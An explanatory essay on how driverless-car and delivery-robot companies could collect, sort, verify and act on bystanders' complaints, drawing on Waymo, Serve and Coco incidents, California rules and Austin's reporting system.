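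The honking is a clear case of a design that left out an interest, the neighbours' need to sleep. The horns worked as Waymo intended, and the feature might have looked like an improvement if judged only by the number of collisions.

Sophia Tung, a resident who woke to the horns around 5 a.m., set up a 24-hour livestream of the car park. She told The Verge that on the first night after Waymo updated the software, several cars missed the car park and queued in a cul-de-sac next to her building. The honking returned despite at least two updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director, then appeared on the livestream to apologise, answer Tung's questions and promise another fix.

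Many complainants get no public response, but Waymo gave one. Tung's two cameras, which were pointed at the car park, were the main reason outsiders could see that the early fixes had failed. A company can rely less on luck if it routinely collects bystanders' reports, sorts them, checks them against its logs, sets requirements for the faults it confirms and publishes whether its fixes worked.

### Give bystanders somewhere to report

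Austin does much of the first step. Residents can report a driverless car to 311, the city's non-emergency line. Staff add reports from other city departments, update a public dashboard every Monday and pass safety risks on to the companies, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. In March 2026 the dashboard listed 230 issues since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers' directions (The Texas Tribune (2026)).

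The city does not validate the reports, and it leaves out incidents that people describe only on social media. A livestream like Tung's would not have counted unless someone had also called 311.

KVUE reported that some Austin officials objected to city workers doing this job for the companies. The city could reasonably ask the companies to pay, but it has a good reason to keep running the line itself. Organisations tend to filter out bad news, and a company that received all the complaints could decide which ones anyone else saw. The city's page also lists contacts for six companies, but only Waymo's entry has a link for filing a complaint, and Tesla's gives the address of its press office.

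Dallas residents cannot get incident reports on driverless cars through their city, according to the Dallas Observer (2026). Chicago has a 311 category for delivery robots, which Popular Science attributes to how common incidents have become.

The number of reports also depends on how people can make them. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots, and the official in charge told Next City that complaints are infrequent. In Chicago, with about 100 robots, Josh Robertson's petition had collected hundreds of incident reports by February 2026. Santa Monica's robots may behave better or have wider pavements, but Chicago residents also had a web page for reporting incidents and a campaigner handing out flyers.

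### Police notices in California

Since 1 July 2026, California police have had a formal way to report a moving violation by a car with no driver. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. An officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
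2. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.
3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer has requested a priority review because the driving seemed to put someone at risk of injury, the company has 24 hours.
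4. The DMV investigates and decides what the company has to fix. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that can't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026).

A company that misses the deadline for forwarding a notice can also lose its permit.

A notice is not a fine, but someone interviewed for ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* thought that whether it was a fine or "just some bookkeeping" mattered less than what happened next. That seems right if the goal is learning, because a company can pay a small fine without finding out what went wrong, whereas an investigation may identify a fault shared by every car that runs the same software.

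Notices won't cover everything residents object to. Honking in a car park or circling a block all night isn't a moving violation, and a resident who sees a car run a stop sign still has to persuade an officer to issue a notice. The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued, so it is too early to say whether the notices have changed how the cars drive.

### Sort each report by what would resolve it

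Developers can usually sort a report by asking two questions. Would the person still object if the machine had done exactly what its developer intended? If not, the report describes an execution failure. If so, would the person still object if the developer changed what the machine was meant to do but kept the service running? If not, the report points to an interest the developer left out. Otherwise, it points to a dispute over deployment itself.

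A complaint letter often makes several kinds of claims, so staff should apply these questions to each claim separately. An engineer can investigate why a robot stopped on a crossing, and a manager can move robots that wait at someone's gate, but neither can settle whether robots should replace couriers.

No robotaxi or delivery robot company appears to publish its complaints sorted this way. The incident categories on Austin's dashboard mostly describe what a car did, so a complaint that nobody asked for residents' consent has no obvious place there.

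A company also has a financial interest in how it sorts complaints, because it doesn't have to fix the ones it labels "political". To guard against this, it could have someone outside the company sort a random sample of the same reports, then publish how often the two sets of labels differed.

### Check the logs and count the opportunities

If a report gives a time and place, the company can find the cars that were nearby and watch their video. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their teams review "all evidence", including video, when someone reports a safety issue. But neither company has published how many of those reports proved accurate.

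If the video confirms a report, the company should search for the same behaviour across its fleet and divide the number of cases by the number of times it could have happened. For blocked driveways, the divisor might be the number of stops on streets with driveways.

Residents may need to know how many times a day a problem happens on their street, while engineers may need the rate per stop. Suppose robotaxis make 100 stops a day on a street and block a driveway on 2% of them, or twice a day. A year later, the company has halved the rate to 1%, but the cars now make 400 stops a day, so they block driveways four times a day. The company's claim that its cars have improved and the residents' complaint that the problem has doubled are both true, and publishing both figures would show why.

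Parking tickets are an example of a count that needs a denominator. Gazetteer SF reports that Waymo received an average of more than 106 a week in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, up from about 11 a week in 2024, when it received 589 in total. Fines since January 2025 totaled $957,008. Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200 in the last year of that period, so growth explains part of the increase. Working out whether each car parks worse than before would also require the size of the fleet in 2024, the number of stops in the city, and some idea of whether parking officers had changed how they treat the cars.

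Companies sometimes publish their successes but not their failures. After the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Without the number of signals where cars got stuck, readers can't tell whether the failure rate was 1% or 20%.

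### Turn a confirmed fault into a requirement

The Dallas Observer reported that video from around the time of a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows a Waymo blocking an ambulance. In its account of what appears to be the same incident, the Austin Chronicle reported that fire and police crews tried for several minutes to direct Waymo cars with hand signals while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff. City officials said the initial blockage had not affected patient care.

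A requirement helps engineers more when they can check whether a car has met it. A promise to "respond better to emergencies" is too vague to check, but California's rules are more specific. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When local emergency officials declare an area off limits, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

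The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, but a stalled car may receive the instruction and not move. The rules require cars already inside to leave, but a time limit on their departure would be a better test of what fire crews need.

Austin can't impose such a rule because Texas bars cities from regulating the cars. Instead, its dispatch system automatically emails companies about emergencies, and the city expects their cars to stay 1,000 feet away for an hour (Bray (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Update*). To check whether they do, the city could ask companies how many of their cars were within that distance five minutes after each email, and publish their answers or any refusals to answer.

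Developers also need to check what the cars might do to meet each requirement. Waymo's Chris Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, but that road rules can conflict. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck shouldn't obstruct traffic, but it also shouldn't cross a double yellow line. If Waymo required its cars only to clear a blocked lane quickly, some might pull out in front of oncoming traffic. Waymo's attempt to keep its cars from delaying buses led some to drive past stopped school buses.

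A better requirement might be that when cars block a lane, 95% of them clear it within two minutes, with no increase in near misses. These figures are only examples, and the people who have to wait behind the cars should have some say in setting them.

### Test the fix, publish the result and answer

A company can easily declare a fix successful too soon. Suppose its cars illegally pass one in every 1,000 stopped school buses they meet. If a software update makes no difference at all, the chance that they will still get through the next 500 encounters without a violation is

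$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%.$$

They would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to bring that chance down to 5%. A company announcing a fix should therefore say how many times its cars have faced the same situation since.

Waymo's trouble on freeways shows the risk of returning too early. In June 2026, after 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, it took its cars off freeways until it could update their software (Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Paoletto reported that the DMV banned the cars from California's freeways in November, citing incursions that recurred despite corrective actions.

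Regulators should publish full counts too. NHTSA said that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo's fix, but Bot Mutiny points out that the total is hidden. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, and the cars met five times as many stopped buses in the second period. The incident rate would then have fallen by 70%. The fix would still have failed to eliminate the fault, but parents could see that it had partly worked. If the cars had met the same number of stopped buses in both periods, the rate would have risen by 50%.

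Documented changes after complaints often lack a published measurement of what followed:

| Complaint | What the company changed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time honking, San Francisco, 2024 | Waymo updated the software at least twice | Honking returned; no published count of honks per night |
| Passing school buses, Austin, 2025 | Waymo updated the software and issued a recall | The school district counted more violations; NHTSA is investigating |
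| Cars stuck during the power cut, San Francisco, 2025 | Waymo promised an update | No published comparison with a later power cut |
| Robots hitting bus shelters, Chicago, 2026 | Serve made its robots slow down near shelters; Coco told operators never to drive through them | No published test results |

Well-measured examples of routing changes are even harder to find. The Austin figures are the most useful in the table because the school district had its own cameras and kept counting after Waymo said the problem was fixed.

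The company should also tell the people who complained whether it found the incident, what it changed and, if it changed nothing, why not. Nihalani gave Tung part of that information on her livestream.

### Send disputes over deployment to public bodies

A software update can't settle a taxi driver's objection that robotaxis threaten his job, because the answer depends on how much the city values that job. For an objection like this, a company should explain which public body decides, pass the objection on if the driver agrees, and give that body the data it needs.

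The right body depends on the place. In Texas it is mainly the state, which gave its motor vehicle department power over permits in 2025. In Chicago it is the city council, which must act for delivery robots to continue after May 2027. Coco told CBS News it was willing to meet Robertson. A meeting could help with blocked pavements, but it couldn't replace the public hearing he asked for, because neither he nor Coco can decide for other residents.

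A local rule can address how robotaxis behave without settling whether they should be on the streets. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Fines might give companies a stronger reason to keep their cars out of fire crews' way, but they would not address objections about lost work.

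Public bodies may also hear more from companies than from residents. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* goes through the new rules clause by clause and explains what changed after public comments, which is a good model for answering people. But several changes, including revised definitions of remote workers, followed comments from the industry. Companies have staff who can read draft regulations and comment on definitions, but a cyclist who was nearly hit probably doesn't have that help. Companies that refer objectors to a regulator should at least publish the evidence they give that regulator, so that objectors can respond.

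### Why fewer complaints is the wrong target

A manager who sees complaints as the problem may try to reduce them, and can do so without improving anything. Suppose robotaxis make 1,000 trips on each of two streets, A and B, and 20 of the trips on each include a bad stop, such as one that blocks a driveway. Residents report half of the bad stops on A and a tenth of those on B. The company then moves 800 trips from A to B. If the rate of bad stops stays the same, complaints fall from 12 to about 6, but there are still 40 bad stops.

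| | Trips before | Bad stops before | Complaints before | Trips after | Bad stops after | Complaints after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street A | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Street B | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 1,800 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 40 | 12 | 2,000 | 40 | 5.6 |

Complaints fall by more than half, but there are still 40 bad stops. The change has shifted 16 of them onto the people least likely to complain.

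If a company's routing software counts each complaint against a route, it will send more vehicles to streets where people complain less, even if nobody intends this. Waymo may have done something similar by hand in Chandler, when it preferred to route its vans away from an angry man's neighbourhood.

If the company knew how often people on each street report bad stops, it could correct for the difference. Dividing complaints by the reporting rate gives

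$$\frac{10}{0.5} + \frac{2}{0.1} = 40$$

bad stops before the change, and

$$\frac{2}{0.5} + \frac{3.6}{0.1} = 40$$

after it. To learn the reporting rates, it would have to review a random sample of trips from both streets. Once it knows what a bad stop looks like, though, it may be able to count them directly in its logs. Complaints are then most useful for finding out what to count, and the company should try to reduce the bad stops themselves.

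A better complaint system can make the numbers look worse. If the city set up an easy reporting line on street B and residents reported half of the bad stops there too, complaints would rise from 12 to 20 with no change in the driving. A manager whose bonus depended on low complaint numbers would have a reason to oppose the line.

### Protecting a camera doesn't explain the paint

Companies also have to protect their cars against attack. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) presents a system for cameras that someone has covered with paint, stickers or mud. One program determines whether something is obstructing the image, a second identifies the pattern, and a third marks the affected pixels. The system then tries to restore the missing part and checks the result before passing it to the object-detection software.

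Detecting the obstruction worked well. The first program was right 97% of the time and the second 99%, though these tests used artificial obstructions added to ordinary driving images. Restoring the image was much harder. In 500 obstructed images, an object detector found on average 59% of the objects it had found in the clean versions. Copying the missing pixels from a clean image raised this to 97% when the two images lined up exactly, but only to 80% when they were two pixels out of line.

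When the system chose a repair method for each type of obstruction and used every result, the detector found only 30% of the objects, fewer than when the paint was left alone. Rejecting bad repairs raised the figure to 61%, barely better than doing nothing. The check for bad repairs compared each one with the clean image, which a car on the street would usually lack. Choudhry and Das leave a check that works without the clean image to future research.

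Even so, detecting that someone has blocked a car's camera is useful because the car can then slow down, rely on other sensors or call for help. Companies have a duty to protect passengers like Sherman Watson, who sat in a stationary Waymo for ten minutes while vandals attacked it. They could protect passengers better by, for example, letting them contact someone who can move the car.

REVIVE's categories describe the shape of an obstruction, such as a band across the top of the image or a patch in the middle, so mud from a puddle and mud thrown by an angry neighbour could get the same label. Even with a perfect version, a company might know that someone on one street covers a camera every Friday but not that its cars block that person's garage. If protection keeps the cars running, managers may also have less reason to ask why people interfere with them. Choudhry and Das don't set out to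 explain why people attack, so this isn't a criticism of their system, but a company would need other evidence to find the cause.

### Learning from an attack without rewarding it

After an attack, a company should first look after anyone in danger and report the crime. Its engineers can then review what its cars had been doing on that street in the previous weeks, as they would after a letter of complaint. They may find nothing, since the attacker may have been drunk or angry about something else. If they find that cars had been blocking the same driveway every night, the company has learned of a fault, regardless of what anyone thinks of the attacker.

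The company should then make only the changes it would have made if residents had reported the same facts in a polite letter. If it withdraws robotaxis from a street a day after people throw eggs at them, but leaves letters unanswered for a month, residents will learn that vandalism works better than writing. But it should still fix a confirmed fault that a vandal pointed to, because refusing would punish neighbours who took no part in the vandalism.

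This rule works only if peaceful complaints get results. A company that investigates every attack within a day should investigate a well-documented complaint at least as quickly. When it announces a fix, it should cite the logs and any peaceful complaints that supported the change, but should not list the attack as a reason.

Sometimes a company has to withdraw cars at once to protect people, as Waymo did in downtown Los Angeles during the 2025 protests. It can keep this safety measure from becoming a concession by stating in advance the conditions for the cars' return, such as the end of the unrest.

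The company should also keep its complaint line separate from its security work. If residents suspect that the company searches complaints for possible vandals, those with the strongest grievances may stop submitting them. No robotaxi company appears to have published a review of how its cars behaved before an attack, so it is hard to say how often such a review would find fault with the cars' behavior.

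### Panels, co-design and publicity

A company can also ask people what they need before anyone has reason to complain. In co-design, the people a product will affect help design it. A public panel can advise the company on decisions over a longer period.

The choice of participants largely determines what a company can learn. Deng and He based their design framework for robotaxis on riders' experience alone, including their own. The framework covers a passenger's journey from hailing a car to drop-off, but leaves out the pedestrians the car passes. Han and colleagues learned about robots that stop in a wheelchair's path because they asked people with mobility disabilities.

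Critics charge that participation often serves as publicity. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens get, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism when nothing ensures that officials will act on what they hear. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues accuse the technology industry of a similar practice, which they call "participation-washing".

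Serve's free-lunch event in Chicago's 6th Ward is open to this charge because the company had already planned to expand there. The event would be a better example of participation if Serve could point to something it changed in response to residents' comments.

Several conditions would make the charge much harder to sustain:

- Someone other than the company chooses the participants, partly at random, and includes people from streets that send few complaints. The company pays for their time but can't dismiss them.
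- The panel meets while the company can still change its plans, and sees the relevant logs and complaint data.
- Participants can add to the agenda. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a 2021 delivery robot pilot in four cities, told Next City that residents at public events ask why officials are worrying about robots when broken pavements keep children from walking to school safely. A panel that could discuss only the robots' design would have to ignore that.
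- The company answers each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, and the panel can publish its disagreements.
- The panel has some power of its own, such as the right to order an independent check of a street or delay an expansion there until the company has answered.

Of these conditions, companies are most likely to resist the last, and they have a reasonable argument. A dozen residents can't speak for a city, and they could use a delay to block a service that their neighbours want. A short, fixed limit on any delay would reduce that risk, and if the panel and the company still disagreed, a public body could decide.

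Even a well-run panel can't consent on behalf of everyone else on the street. A company that cites its panel as proof that the community agrees is using the panel for publicity, even if the company has followed all the panel's advice.

Chicago's 1st Ward met the hardest condition without a formal panel when Daniel La Spata ruled out expansion there after hearing from residents. But those residents had volunteered their views, so people who wanted more robots may have had too little influence.
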